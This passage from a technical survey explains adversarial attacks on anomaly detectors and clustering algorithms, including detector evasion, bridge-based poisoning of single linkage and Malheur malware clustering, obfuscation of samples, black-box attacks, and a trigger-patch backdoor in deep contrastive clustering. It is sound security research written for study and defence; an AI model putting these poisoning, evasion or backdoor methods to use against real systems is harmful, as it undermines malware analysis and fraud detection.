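The test favored the attacker, whose samples exactly matched the intrusions used to measure the damage. Biggio and colleagues also chose only two values of γ, to make the contrast clear, so the experiment does not identify the best setting. It does show that a designer can make a detector much more resistant to poisoning with only a small loss of ordinary accuracy.

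### Evading a trained detector

An anomaly detector has learned only the normal class, so to evade it an attacker has to make the malicious sample look normal. Against the detector with a fixed radius, the shortest path is to move the sample straight towards the mean until it enters the sphere. As with malware classifiers, the difficulty is keeping the attack working. In 2006 Prahlad Fogla and Wenke Lee described blending attacks, which encrypt malicious traffic so that its byte statistics resemble those of normal traffic. Matching the frequencies of byte sequences exactly is computationally hard, but according to Kloft and Laskov, approximate methods work well enough in practice, at least for short sequences.

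An attacker who can only send queries can also efficiently evade some detectors. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* extended the problem that Lowd and Meek had studied for linear classifiers to classifiers in which one of the two regions is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. If the normal region is convex, an attacker can use a polynomial number of queries to find an accepted point at almost the smallest possible distance from the desired attack, for all the usual measures of distance. The sphere and the normal region of the PCA detector are both convex, so the result covers them if the attacker can set the feature values freely. However, a network detector usually reports its verdicts to an administrator, not to the sender.

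Many newer detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that compress an input to a shorter list of numbers and then try to reconstruct it. A network trained on normal data reconstructs similar data well, so the detector flags any input with a large reconstruction error:

‖*x* − *R*(*x*)‖² > *t*

where *R*(*x*) is the reconstruction and *t* the threshold. The PCA detector is a linear version of the same idea, because its remainder is the part of a measurement that the principal components can't reconstruct. An attacker who knows the autoencoder can follow the gradient of the reconstruction error downwards, just as in an attack on a classifier's score, while keeping the input harmful.

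That last condition can be hard to meet when the detector monitors physical equipment. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues report that attackers have difficulty doing serious physical damage while evading a neural network detector, and suggest that they may therefore turn to poisoning. This is probably because the damage itself changes the sensor readings. For example, someone who wants to overfill a tank has to raise the water level, which the detector monitors.

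Malware changes over time, so some systems combine a malware classifier with a drift detector, which finds data that no longer resemble what the classifier learned from. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) note that attacks on malware classifiers are well known, but that it was unclear how these attacks would affect a classifier and a drift detector working together. They study both evasion and poisoning of drift detectors. To evade the combined system, malware must look harmless to the classifier without looking unfamiliar to the drift detector, so testing either one alone can give a misleading picture of the system's security.

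## How the classifier framework was rewritten for clustering

A clustering algorithm only sorts points into groups. Unlike an anomaly detector, it doesn't judge whether an input is normal, and an analyst has to work out what each group means. Police forces, customs services and fraud investigators use clustering to look for people who don't want to be found.

In *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008) argued that the illicit activities of such people make their records unusual, but only slightly, because of their efforts to appear ordinary. They concluded that these records form small clusters on the fringes of normal ones, where many common algorithms cannot detect them. Suppose a bank groups its customers by the number and size of their cash deposits, and a few money launderers keep their figures just outside the range typical of restaurants. An algorithm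 that assigns each customer to the nearest group will put them with the restaurants. In *Tips for Adversarial Analytics*, Skillicorn gives the example of k-means, which represents each cluster by its mean and tends to absorb nearby points.

Dutrisac and Skillicorn also subverted more sophisticated algorithms by adding a few carefully chosen records. In one attack, they placed points between two clusters so that the algorithm merged the clusters. Later authors call such a point a bridge.

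This work began as research on how to resist surveillance. In the 2007 master's thesis *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World*, Dutrisac argued that existing counter-surveillance techniques interfered with data collection or with the action taken afterwards, but neglected the analysis in between. Dutrisac presented counter-surveillance as a way to test surveillance practices and protect civil liberties, so the "attacker" here need not be a criminal.

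### Translating the terms

In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Ariu and colleagues (2013) developed a general way to test clustering algorithms. They took the attack model for classifiers described earlier and redefined every part that depended on labels or a trained model.

| Term | For a classifier | For a clustering algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity violation | Malicious samples get past the system, which otherwise works normally | Chosen samples move to a different cluster, and the other samples stay grouped as before |
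| Availability violation | As many errors as possible | As large a change to the whole grouping as possible |
| Privacy violation | The attacker extracts confidential information from the learner | The attacker learns about the system's users by reverse-engineering the clustering |
| Specificity | The attacker aims at particular samples or at any sample | The attacker aims to regroup particular samples or any samples |
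| Influence | Over training data, or only over inputs to the trained classifier | Over the data being clustered |
| Knowledge | Training data, features, algorithm, trained parameters | Data, features, algorithm, its settings and starting values |
| Damage | Error rate or a similar measure | Distance between the clusterings with and without the attack |

The old definition of an integrity violation required a malicious class, which clustering generally lacks. Under the new definition, the attacker succeeds if the samples they chose end up in the group they wanted. A malware author might want a new program grouped with an old, well-understood family so that analysts don't examine it closely. The rest of the grouping should stay the same, since a sudden change could attract attention.

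Evasion requires a trained model, and clustering has no separate stage in which such a model is applied to new data. The algorithm processes all the data at once, so anyone who alters a sample also alters the data used to form the clusters. Biggio and colleagues therefore treat all such manipulation as causative. They allow that someone might mount an exploratory attack just to learn about the algorithm, without necessarily changing any data.

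That holds for clustering algorithms but not for every system that uses one. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) describes Malheur, an open-source tool that clusters malicious programs by their behaviour and can then assign new programs to those clusters. An attacker could alter a program at that later stage, which would be ordinary evasion.

The assumption that an attacker can add data is realistic for malware. Security companies collect samples through honeypots (machines left vulnerable on purpose) and from public services such as VirusTotal. Anyone can send samples to these sources, but an outsider can't change other people's samples. This is the insertion model that Huang and colleagues described for classifiers.

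### Measuring damage without an error rate

Without true labels, there are no errors to count, so Biggio and colleagues compare the clustering under attack with the one the algorithm produces without the attack. They compare pairs of points rather than checking whether each point has kept its cluster number, because the numbers are arbitrary. Swapping the numbers of clusters 1 and 2 doesn't change the grouping.

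Let *Y* be a matrix with a row for each point and a column for each cluster, in which an entry is 1 if the point belongs to the cluster and 0 if not. The product *YY*ᵀ, where ᵀ marks a transpose, has a row and a column for every point. It contains a 1 wherever two points share a cluster and a 0 wherever they don't. If *Z* is the assignment matrix after the attack, the distance is

*d*(*Y*, *Z*) = ‖*YY*ᵀ − *ZZ*ᵀ‖

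in the Frobenius norm, which means squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Each pair that the attack has joined or separated appears twice in the matrix. The distance is therefore the square root of twice the number of changed pairs, although Biggio and colleagues loosely describe it as a count of them. The entries of *Y* can also be probabilities, for algorithms that assign points to clusters only partially.

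*Y* and *Z* include only the original points when used to measure the damage from poisoning. The attacker wants to disrupt everyone else's data, and Biggio and colleagues explain in their 2014 paper that counting the attack points could distort the result.

Statisticians already used closely related measures. The share of pairs that two clusterings treat differently is the Rand distance, according to *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance and the adjusted Rand* (2019). The square of the Frobenius distance equals the Mirkin index, for which *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) gives the formula

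Σ *a*ᵢ² + Σ *b*ⱼ² − 2 Σ *n*ᵢⱼ²

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the cluster sizes in the two clusterings and *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of points that cluster *i* of one shares with cluster *j* of the other. With this formula, a tester can calculate the distance from cluster sizes without building two enormous matrices.

Unlike an error rate, the distance measures how much an attack changes the clustering, not how much harm it does. If the original clustering was poor, an attack could increase the distance while making the groups more accurate. The distance also gives more weight to large clusters. Merging two clusters of 100 points each changes 10,000 pairs, while merging two clusters of 10 changes only 100. An attacker who maximises the distance will therefore tend to attack large groups, even if an analyst cares more about a small new family of malware.

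### Poisoning and obfuscation as optimisation problems

Let *D* be the original data, *f* the clustering algorithm and *C* = *f*(*D*) the clustering without an attack. As in the attack model for classifiers, the attacker looks for the best permitted version *A*′ of some initial samples *A*:

maximise E[*G*(*A*′, θ)] with *A*′ in Ω(*A*)

where Ω(*A*) is the set of permitted versions, *G* measures success and θ again stands for the details of the system. An attacker who is unsure about θ averages over the possibilities, weighted by their probability. Under perfect knowledge there is only one possibility, so the average disappears.

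In a poisoning attack, the attacker tries to change the clustering of the original data as much as possible:

maximise *d*(*C*, *f*ᴅ(*D* ∪ *A*′))

with at most *m* points in *A*′ and every feature between a lower and an upper limit. The subscript in *f*ᴅ means that the algorithm clusters all the data, but only the grouping of the original points counts. The attacker can make up the points from scratch, because they have no purpose except to disrupt the clustering. This is an indiscriminate availability violation.

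In an obfuscation attack, the attacker wants to hide particular samples in an existing cluster. Let *C*ᵗ be the clustering the attacker would like to see. It groups the original data exactly as *C* does and puts the attack samples wherever the attacker wants them. The attacker's problem is to

minimise *d*(*C*ᵗ, *f*(*D* ∪ *A*′)) with ‖*a*′ᵢ − *a*ᵢ‖ ≤ *d*ₘₐₓ for every sample *i*

where *a*ᵢ is a sample before the change and *a*′ᵢ the same sample afterwards. The distance includes the attack samples this time, because their grouping is what the attacker cares about. The limit *d*ₘₐₓ reflects the need to keep a malicious program working. In the terms of the table, obfuscation is a targeted integrity violation.

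The attacks on support vector machines described earlier followed a gradient, but the clustering algorithm that Biggio and colleagues attacked has no useful gradient. Moving an attack point slightly usually changes nothing, until two whole clusters merge, and no formula predicts the new clustering. An attacker could try random changes and rerun the algorithm after each one, but this would take a very large number of runs. Biggio and colleagues therefore looked for a shortcut based on how the algorithm forms its clusters.

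### A bridge between two pairs of points

They chose single-linkage hierarchical clustering because security tools often used it. The algorithm starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their nearest members. A tree diagram called a dendrogram records each merge and its distance. To get a grouping, the user cuts the tree at a chosen distance. Two points then share a cluster if a chain of links connects them and each link is no longer than that distance.

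Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* describes this merge rule as local, because it depends only on where two clusters come closest and not on their overall shape. A chain of points can therefore join clusters that are otherwise far apart.

Suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 2, 5 and 7. The gaps between neighbours are 2, 3 and 2, so any cut of at least 2 and less than 3 gives the clusters {0, 2} and {5, 7}. An attacker then adds a point at 3.5, halfway across the middle gap. The gaps become 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and the table shows every clustering that the user can now obtain.

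| Cut | Clusters of the original points | Changed pairs | Distance from the original clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | {0}, {2}, {5}, {7} | 2 | 2 |
| From 1.5 to just under 2 | {0}, {2, 5}, {7} | 3 | 2.45 |
| 2 or more | {0, 2, 5, 7} | 4 | 2.83 |

No cut restores the clusters {0, 2} and {5, 7}, because any cut long enough to keep 0 with 2 also joins 2 to 5 through the bridge. The least damaging cut puts each point in its own cluster, at a distance of √4 = 2 from the original clustering. Merging all the points into one cluster gives a distance of √8, or about 2.83.

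This attack works because the points in each original pair were far apart relative to the gap between the pairs. If the points were at 0, 1, 5 and 6, a bridge at 3 would be 2 away from its nearest neighbours. Cutting at a distance between 1 and 2 would preserve both pairs and isolate the attack point. The attacker would need three points, at 2, 3 and 4, to prevent any cut from recovering the original clusters. In general, a single bridge at the midpoint works only if one of the two clusters depends on an internal link at least half as long as the gap between them.

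### Choosing among the possible bridges

With *k* clusters, the cut has removed *k* − 1 links from the tree. Biggio and colleagues take the midpoint of each link as a candidate attack point and add one point at a time, choosing new candidates after each addition. They tested three ways of picking the best candidate:

- *Bridge (Best)* adds each candidate in turn, reruns the clustering algorithm and keeps the candidate that does the most damage. This takes *k* − 1 runs for every attack point.
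- *Bridge (Hard)* saves these runs by assuming that a candidate will merge the two clusters next to it. It calculates the distance that would result and picks the candidate with the highest value, which usually means a bridge between large clusters.
- *Bridge (Soft)* also avoids the runs, but replaces the yes-or-no cluster assignments with probabilities.

To estimate the probabilities, *Bridge (Soft)* measures how densely the points of a cluster *c* lie around a point *x*:

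*p*(*x* | *c*) = (1/|*c*|) Σ exp(−‖*x* − *x*ⱼ‖²/*h*)

The sum runs over the points *x*ⱼ in the cluster, and |*c*| is their number. The probability that *x* belongs to *c* is this density multiplied by the cluster's share of all the data, then scaled so that the probabilities for all clusters add up to 1. Each point belongs almost entirely to its own cluster when *h* is very small, and every point gets nearly the same probabilities when *h* is very large. The paper has these two extremes the wrong way round, but the experiments avoided both by setting *h* near the average distance between points.

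The probabilities help with gaps that a single point can't bridge. In the example with tight pairs, a point at 3 does no damage by itself, so *Bridge (Best)* has no basis for choosing it, even though two more points would complete the connection. Probabilities make the damage change gradually instead of jumping as it does with yes-or-no assignments. *Bridge (Soft)* may therefore begin a bridge between two large, distant clusters even if the first point doesn't yet change any yes-or-no assignments.

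### Tests on artificial data, malware and digits

Biggio and colleagues compared the three methods with two simpler attacks. One placed points at random within the range of the data, and the other tried *k* − 1 random points and kept the best. All results are averages over five runs.

The artificial data were 80 points in two banana-shaped groups, initially divided into four clusters. The attacker could add 20 points, or 20% of the resulting data. The malware test used 475 programs per run, drawn from 1,000 collected in March 2010, and the attacker could add 25 more. Six features, including the number of requests sent and the average address length, described each program's web traffic. The third test used 330 images each of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6, and the attacker could add ten images.

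The table shows how many final clusters the points of each original cluster were spread across, on average. A value of 1 means that the original clusters stayed whole.

| Placement of attack points | Artificial data, 20% attack points | Malware, 5% | Digits, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best of several random points | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Bridge (Best)* | 2.40 | 1.49 | 33.9 |
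| *Bridge (Hard)* | 3.75 | 2.41 | 34.0 |
| *Bridge (Soft)* | 3.85 | 2.76 | 33.9 |

On the artificial data, the attacks split the four original clusters into about 7 to 14, depending on the method. *Bridge (Best)* checked the true effect of every candidate, but it fragmented the clusters less than the two approximations did. It always chose the candidate with the largest immediate gain. In the malware test, *Bridge (Soft)* pulled ahead of it as the number of attack points grew, by which time *Bridge (Soft)* had completed bridges that needed several points.

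In the malware test, about 9 original clusters became 20 to 25. Random points did no harm, because the algorithm put each one in its own cluster. A company writing detection rules from the clusters would have had to work with fragments of malware families.

The malware test was simpler than a real attack. Biggio and colleagues reproduced only the first stage of an existing two-stage system, replaced its algorithm with single linkage, and let the attack points take any feature values within the range of the data. Such a point might not correspond to a malicious program. In their 2014 paper, Biggio and colleagues point out that analysts may never collect a sample that does nothing malicious, which would defeat the attack, so they built their later attack points by adding features to real malware.

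The digit clusters were by far the easiest to break. Biggio and colleagues had chosen images close to the average 0, 1 or 6, so the three clusters were clean before the attack. Two attack images, 0.2% of the data, were enough to split them into 100 clusters, the most the test allowed. The first attack images looked like blends of the digits they were meant to connect, a 0 with a 6 and a 1 with a 6.

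Biggio and colleagues blame the number of features. Each image has 784 pixels, so a random point is almost always far from everything, while a well-placed one does great damage. The half-gap rule may explain why, because two people's 6s differ in many pixels and even neighbouring images within a cluster are fairly far apart. If some of these distances are longer than half the gap to the next digit, a single point at the middle of the gap is enough to make the original clusters impossible to recover. The three datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the number of features is responsible.

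Biggio and colleagues also report that the final digit clusters were almost pure, each containing on average only 1.02 of the original digits. But this average gives a cluster of one image as much weight as a cluster of hundreds. Each of the three digits was spread over 34 of the 100 final clusters, which makes 102 combinations of digit and cluster, or 1.02 per cluster. One large cluster mixing all three digits and 99 small pure ones would give the same figures, so the averages don't establish that the attack kept the digits apart.

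Researchers had already studied the stability of clusterings by adding random noise to the data. In the digit test, however, random images did no damage, so random noise can't replace a simulated attack.

### Hiding 3s among the 6s

For the obfuscation attack, Biggio and colleagues added 100 images of the digit 3, which at first formed a fourth cluster. The attacker wanted them to join the 6s and the other clusters to stay as they were. For each 3, written *a*ᵢ, the attack finds the nearest 6, written *d*ᵢ, and moves the image towards it in a straight line:

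*a*′ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + α(*d*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ), where α = min(1, *d*ₘₐₓ/‖*d*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ‖)

If the 6 is within *d*ₘₐₓ of the original image, α is 1 and the altered image is an exact copy of the 6. Otherwise, the image moves *d*ₘₐₓ toward the 6.

As *d*ₘₐₓ grew, the cluster of 3s first broke into two or three pieces, some of which joined the 6s. When *d*ₘₐₓ was between about 3 and 4, the algorithm found three clusters, almost exactly as the attacker wanted. A change of 3.5 spread evenly over all 784 pixels alters each by an eighth of the range from black to white. The altered images still looked much like 3s.

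When *d*ₘₐₓ exceeded 4, however, the number of clusters rose back to four, and some of the altered images separated from the 6s. At the intermediate setting, some images had stopped between the two groups and connected the others to the 6s. With a larger *d*ₘₐₓ, these images moved closer to the 6s and no longer connected the rest. This can't happen when a spammer alters a message to evade a trained filter, because one altered message doesn't affect how the filter judges the next.

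The reversal comes from a weakness in the attack and doesn't show that the clustering resists large changes. An attacker allowed to move images by 5 is also allowed to move them by 3.5, so the best possible attack can't get worse as the limit rises. Athalye and colleagues later listed the same symptom, a larger limit that brings no more success, among the signs of a faulty test of a classifier. A tester who trusted the results for limits above 4 would overestimate the algorithm's security.

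Biggio and colleagues concluded from the bridges that a smarter attacker could connect the two groups by altering only a few of the 3s. They didn't test this attack. It would matter to a malware author who can modify one new variant but not the hundred already in a company's collection.

### Why the choice of cut favours the defender

A hierarchical algorithm produces a tree of clusterings, so the measured damage depends on where the tester cuts the tree. In the poisoning tests, Biggio and colleagues had the algorithm select the cut closest to the clustering produced without an attack. In the obfuscation test, it selected the cut that kept the altered 3s as close as possible to their original grouping.

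A real system couldn't do this, because it would have to know the clustering it was trying to recover. It would use some other rule, such as choosing the cut with the best Davies-Bouldin index, which measures how compact and well separated clusters are. Biggio and colleagues used this index to pick the original malware clusters. For the same attack points and the same permitted numbers of clusters, the damage would be at least as great with any other cut. In the four-point example, the favourable rule gives a distance of 2, and a user who chose a single cluster would get 2.83.

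On the digits, the number of clusters reached the permitted maximum of 100, so a defender allowed to use more might have done better.

The rule also affects the kind of damage an attack does. Merging two clusters of *n* points each changes *n*² pairs, while breaking both into single points changes only *n*(*n* − 1). If those are the only options, the rule selects the fragments, even though an analyst might find 2*n* separate points less useful than one mixed group. This helps explain why bridges, which are designed to join clusters, mostly broke them up. When Biggio and colleagues fixed the cut before the attack in their 2014 experiments, similar bridges merged clusters instead.

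### Perfect knowledge, one algorithm and no defence

In every test by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker knew the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings. They left the study of less informed attackers to later work and suggested using their results to judge how close such attackers come to the worst case. The gap may be large, because a bridge between clusters depends on the exact positions of the two nearest points in neighbouring clusters, and an attacker who has collected similar data will find different points. The results aren't a strict upper limit on the damage, though, because the attacks add one point at a time and may miss more damaging combinations.

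Biggio and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other algorithms. Bridges are so effective against single linkage because it measures the distance between two clusters by their closest pair of points. The researchers expect methods based on averages, such as k-means, to withstand poisoning better, though not necessarily obfuscation.

Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues proved in *Clustering Oligarchies* (2013) that k-means resists small sets of added points if the original data form balanced, well-separated clusters. The guarantee gets stronger as the separation grows and as the added points become a smaller share of the data. It requires a limit on how far away the added points can be, because one extreme outlier can defeat all the standard methods they studied.

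They found no such protection for single linkage or for two other common linkage methods, which measure the distance between clusters by the average distance between their points or by the distance between their farthest points. If the user always asks for *k* clusters, their attack adds *k* − 1 points far from the data and from one another, rather than bridges. Each added point forms its own cluster, which leaves all the original points in the one remaining cluster. In the four-point example, if the attacker adds a point at 20 and the user asks for two clusters, the result is {0, 2, 5, 7} and {20}.

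This attack would fail under the rule Biggio and colleagues used. The algorithm could switch to three clusters and recover {0, 2} and {5, 7}, just as it isolated the random points in their tests. An attacker therefore needs to know both which algorithm the system uses and how it sets the number of clusters.

Skillicorn considers hierarchical clustering useful for finding adversaries, because a small group of their records may appear in the tree as a branch that joins the rest late. With single linkage, adversaries could make that branch join early by adding a few records between their own and a normal group.

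The only defence Biggio and colleagues tested was letting the algorithm change the number of clusters. They suggested modelling clustering as a game between the algorithm and the attacker, as other researchers had done for classifiers, or designing the algorithm around assumptions about how an attack changes the data. They also proposed looking for mathematical limits on how much one added point can change a clustering.

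## Later attacks on clustering and defences against them

In 2013 Biggio and colleagues defeated single linkage with bridges, but they warned against applying the result to other algorithms. Researchers have since disrupted complete linkage, DBSCAN, k-means and neural network clustering too, although each algorithm fails in its own way and some attacks need far more control over the data than others.

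### Malheur and the limits of real programs

The early bridges were points whose features the attacker chose freely. In 2014 Biggio and colleagues tried to build bridges from real malware and use them against Malheur, the open-source tool described earlier. Malheur runs each program in an isolated environment and records its system calls. In the configuration they attacked, each feature is 1 if a type of event occurs and 0 if not, and Malheur then scales each program's feature vector to length 1.

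The attacker could add behaviour to a malicious program but not remove any, because removal might break it. Usually no program lies exactly at the midpoint between two others, because an event either occurs or doesn't. So the attack copies one of the two programs and adds events from the other until the copy is about equally far from both. Suppose one program produces only event A and the other only event B. After scaling, they lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. A program that produces both events lies at (0.71, 0.71), which is 0.77 from each. In some other cases, the best available copy is farther from both programs than they are from each other, so it doesn't connect them.

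Biggio and colleagues chose the cut on one half of the data and attacked the other half. The data were 3,131 programs gathered up to 2009, and Malheur grouped the attacked half into 40 clusters. Adding 2% attack samples, about 30 programs, reduced these to 5 clusters, and adding 5% merged everything into one. Adding random behaviour to malware had almost no effect. An attacker who knew the true malware families did no better than one who maximised the distance between clusterings.

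The attack stalled before merging all the clusters in a newer collection of 657 programs from five families. Biggio and colleagues suggest this was because the attacker had fewer features to work with, but the difference was small, 78 event types against 85. The damage was still severe, with the distance from the original clustering reaching 250. That corresponds to about 31,250 changed pairs, more than half of those among the 329 programs.

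In all these tests the attacker knew the data and the cut. Malheur's code is public, so an attacker could learn the features from it, collect similar malware and guess the cut. Guessing too low would be safer, but would require more attack samples. Biggio and colleagues left an attacker with this limited knowledge to future work. They also switched off an option that speeds Malheur up by clustering a small set of representative programs. That option adds a step similar to complete linkage, which would have required a substantial redesign of the attack.

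### Complete linkage and DBSCAN

The four points from the previous section, at 0, 2, 5 and 7, show why complete linkage needs a different attack. Under single linkage, a bridge point at 3.5 made it impossible to recover the clusters {0, 2} and {5, 7}. Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest points, so adding a point in the gap doesn't bring them closer. Any cut from 3.5 to just under 7 still separates the original pairs.

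Suppose the attacker adds points at 8.5 and 10.1, outside both clusters. The point at 7 merges with 8.5, and the two then merge with 10.1. The point at 5 is 5.1 away from the farthest member of that group but only 5 away from the farthest member of {0, 2}, so it joins that pair instead. No cut restores the original clusters, because the algorithm never undoes a merge. Biggio and other co-authors published a poisoning attack designed for complete linkage in 2014.

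DBSCAN groups points by density. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least that many points, including itself, lie within the radius, and core points within the radius of each other share a cluster. Suppose the radius is 2, the minimum is 5, and the nearest core points of two clusters are 10 apart. Under single linkage with a cut of 2, an attacker could connect the clusters by adding four evenly spaced points between those two core points. Under DBSCAN, the four added points would have too few neighbours to be core points, so the attacker needs eight, two at each position.

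Crussell and Kegelmeyer published an attack on DBSCAN in 2015. According to *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020), it selects arbitrary clusters and merges them. Crussell had earlier helped develop AnDarwin, a tool that uses clustering to find plagiarised Android apps, so the developer of a plagiarised app would have a motive for such an attack.

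### Attackers who see only the clusters

All of these attacks exploit a clustering algorithm that the attacker knows. In *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) assumed instead that the attacker has the data and can submit altered versions, but sees only the resulting clusters. Their attack picks a few points near another cluster and searches for a pattern of changes to apply to all of them.

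Chhabra and colleagues used images of the digits 1 and 4 to attack four clustering algorithms: k-means, complete linkage, a Gaussian mixture model and Ward's method, which at each step makes the merge that least increases the spread within clusters. They made 25 altered images for each algorithm, and all 100 also fooled the other three. This perfect transfer may simply reflect very large changes, since the attack could change a pixel by up to 40 when pixel values ran only from 0 to 16. The researchers expect less transfer under a tighter limit. They got no good results against spectral clustering, which groups points using a graph of their similarities.

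The same researchers then asked how much damage a single altered point could do. In Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, the attacker takes the point of one cluster that lies closest to the centre of another and solves

maximise *d*(*Y*, *Y*′) with |εⱼ| ≤ Δⱼ for every feature *j*

where *d* is the distance between clusterings from the previous section, *Y* and *Y*′ are the cluster assignments before and after the attack, and εⱼ is the change to feature *j*. The limits Δⱼ keep the point from becoming an outlier, which a defender might discard. The aim is to make other, unaltered points change cluster, an effect called spill-over.

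A small example shows how this can happen in k-means, which tries to minimise the total squared distance from points to their cluster means. Let two points lie at 0, two at 10 and ten at 18. Grouping the points at 10 with those at 0 gives a total of 100, and grouping them with those at 18 gives about 107, so they stay with the points at 0. If the attacker moves one of the points at 10 to 18, grouping the other with the points at 0 gives about 67, and grouping it with those at 18 gives about 59. It therefore changes cluster, although the attacker did not move it. Chhabra and colleagues prove that such points can exist for k-means when the clusters are linearly separable, but they don't prove that every dataset contains one.

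The table shows how many points changed cluster, including the altered one. The last column gives the average for the genetic search by Cinà and colleagues (described below) when it was also limited to altering one point, with the same limit on the size of each change.

| Data and direction | Algorithm | Points per cluster | Spill-over attack | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit images, 4 to 1 | Ward | 181 and 182 | 24 | 24 |
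| Small digit images, 9 to 8 | Ward | 164 and 190 | 21 | 21 |
| MNIST digits, 4 to 1 | Ward | 192 and 208 | 11 | 12 |
| MNIST digits, 3 to 2 | Ward | 176 and 224 | 2 | 12 |
| Wheat kernels | k-means | 79 and 61 | 2 | 2 |
| Hand postures | k-means | 209 and 191 | 5 | 5 |

Altering one point moved at most four others in k-means but up to 23 in Ward's method. The datasets differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the effect may be larger in Ward's method because it never reverses a merge. One altered point can therefore redirect a whole branch of the tree, whereas in k-means it only shifts an average. Cinà and colleagues also noticed that some of the spill-over images contained impossible pixel values. Correcting these values reduced the count from 24 to 21 for the small 4s and from 11 to 9 for the MNIST 4s.

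### A genetic search for small changes

Cinà and colleagues let the attacker alter many points but penalised conspicuous changes. Their attacker solves

minimise φ(*C*(*X*), *C*(*X* + ε)) + λ‖ε‖₀‖ε‖∞

where *X* is the data, *C* the clustering algorithm and ε a table of changes. φ measures the similarity of the two clusterings, ‖ε‖₀ counts the altered entries, ‖ε‖∞ is the largest change, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For φ they used adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Two other measures, including the distance by Biggio and colleagues, worked about as well.

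The search starts from a random table of changes and repeats these steps:

1. Pick an earlier table at random, favouring those that did well, and mix its entries with those of the latest table.
2. Change some entries at random, reset a few to zero, and trim any that exceed the limit.
3. Cluster the altered data and record the score.

Each round uses one query, and the main experiments used 110. To save queries, the attack only tries changes that push points towards the centre of the other cluster. Cinà and colleagues prove that the search almost surely eventually finds the best permitted changes. The proof relies on random mutation giving every permitted table some chance of appearing, so it gives no guarantee about the result after 110 rounds.

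They attacked k-means, Ward's method and spectral clustering on 1,600 images of boots and shirts, and on 1,600 photographs of airplanes, frogs and cars that a neural network had converted to features. On Usenet posts about baseball and guns, they attacked versions of k-means and spectral clustering that run several times and keep the best result. Cluster quality fell in every case as the changes grew. Spectral clustering, which had resisted the 2019 attack, degraded more than k-means on the images. However, at the strongest settings for boots and shirts, the attacker could alter 60% of a cluster, far more than the few per cent that were enough against Malheur.

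Cinà and colleagues tested an attacker with partial knowledge. They computed the attack on one random sample of boots and shirts and applied it to another, and it still damaged the clustering. The attacker therefore did not need the target's data, as long as similar data were available.

They also reported that attacks on clustering transfer to supervised classifiers. They altered images of boots and shirts to mislead k-means, then used them to test two support vector machines, two random forests and a neural network, all trained on 60,000 unaltered images. All five classified the altered images less accurately as the changes grew. This may be unsurprising, because the attack pushes a boot towards the average shirt, which should make it look more like a shirt to any classifier. The experiment also didn't compare the attack with random noise of the same size.

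### Deep clustering and a backdoor without labels

A deep clustering model is a neural network that learns features and cluster assignments together. It outputs a probability for each cluster, and these probabilities change smoothly with the input, so an attacker who knows the network can again follow gradients. The trained network can also assign new images to clusters, which makes evasion possible again. Zheng and Li (2025) note in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* that Chhabra and colleagues later extended their black-box attacks to deep clustering models.

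*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack that needs neither gradients nor labels. It poisons models that learn by comparing two randomly cropped and recoloured views of each image. Training makes the features of the two views more similar and rewards the model for assigning both views to the same cluster. If a trigger survives the cropping and recolouring, it appears in both views and is easier to match than the object in the picture, so the model learns to group images by the trigger.

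The trigger was a small patch of random colours, 50 pixels wide in the main tests, placed at a random position. Each class had its own patch during training. At test time, Zhou and colleagues put the wrong class's patch on each image. The table shows results with 10% of the training images poisoned. Mutual information, here scaled to 100, measures how well the clusters match the true classes.

| Images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with trigger | Mutual information, clean | Mutual information, with trigger |
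|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 88.4% | 73.3% | 85.9 | 55.7 |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 25.1% | 10.1% | 40.6 | 6.4 |
| STL-10 | 76.5% | 10.4% | 68.5 | 43.6 |

On models trained without poison, the same patches lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the damage came from what the poisoned models had learned. With only 5% poisoned, accuracy on ImageNet-10 images with the trigger was still 86.8%, and with 20% it was 58.4%. Three other contrastive models, each with an accuracy of about 90% when trained without poison, fell to between 28.8% and 70.9%. The backdoor was not always well hidden. On clean images of the dogs, poisoning lowered accuracy from 36.6% to 25.1%, which might alert a defender who had some labels.

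With 5% of the data poisoned, accuracy on STL-10 with the trigger was 9.3%. This is below the 10% minimum of the usual measure, which matches the ten clusters to the ten classes in whichever way gives the highest score. Zhou and colleagues may instead have kept the matching from the clean images. If so, whole classes could have moved together to the wrong cluster, which would also explain why mutual information fell much less than accuracy.

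The strongest attack also required the attacker to know the class of each poisoned image, though looking at the image could be enough. When Zhou and colleagues poisoned a single class of ImageNet-10, accuracy with the trigger fell only to 80.5%.

### When clusters provably stay the same

Zheng and Li chose convex clustering because its response to an attack is easier to analyse. The algorithm gives every data point *x*ᵢ a representative *y*ᵢ and solves

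minimise ½ Σ ‖*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ‖² + γ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖

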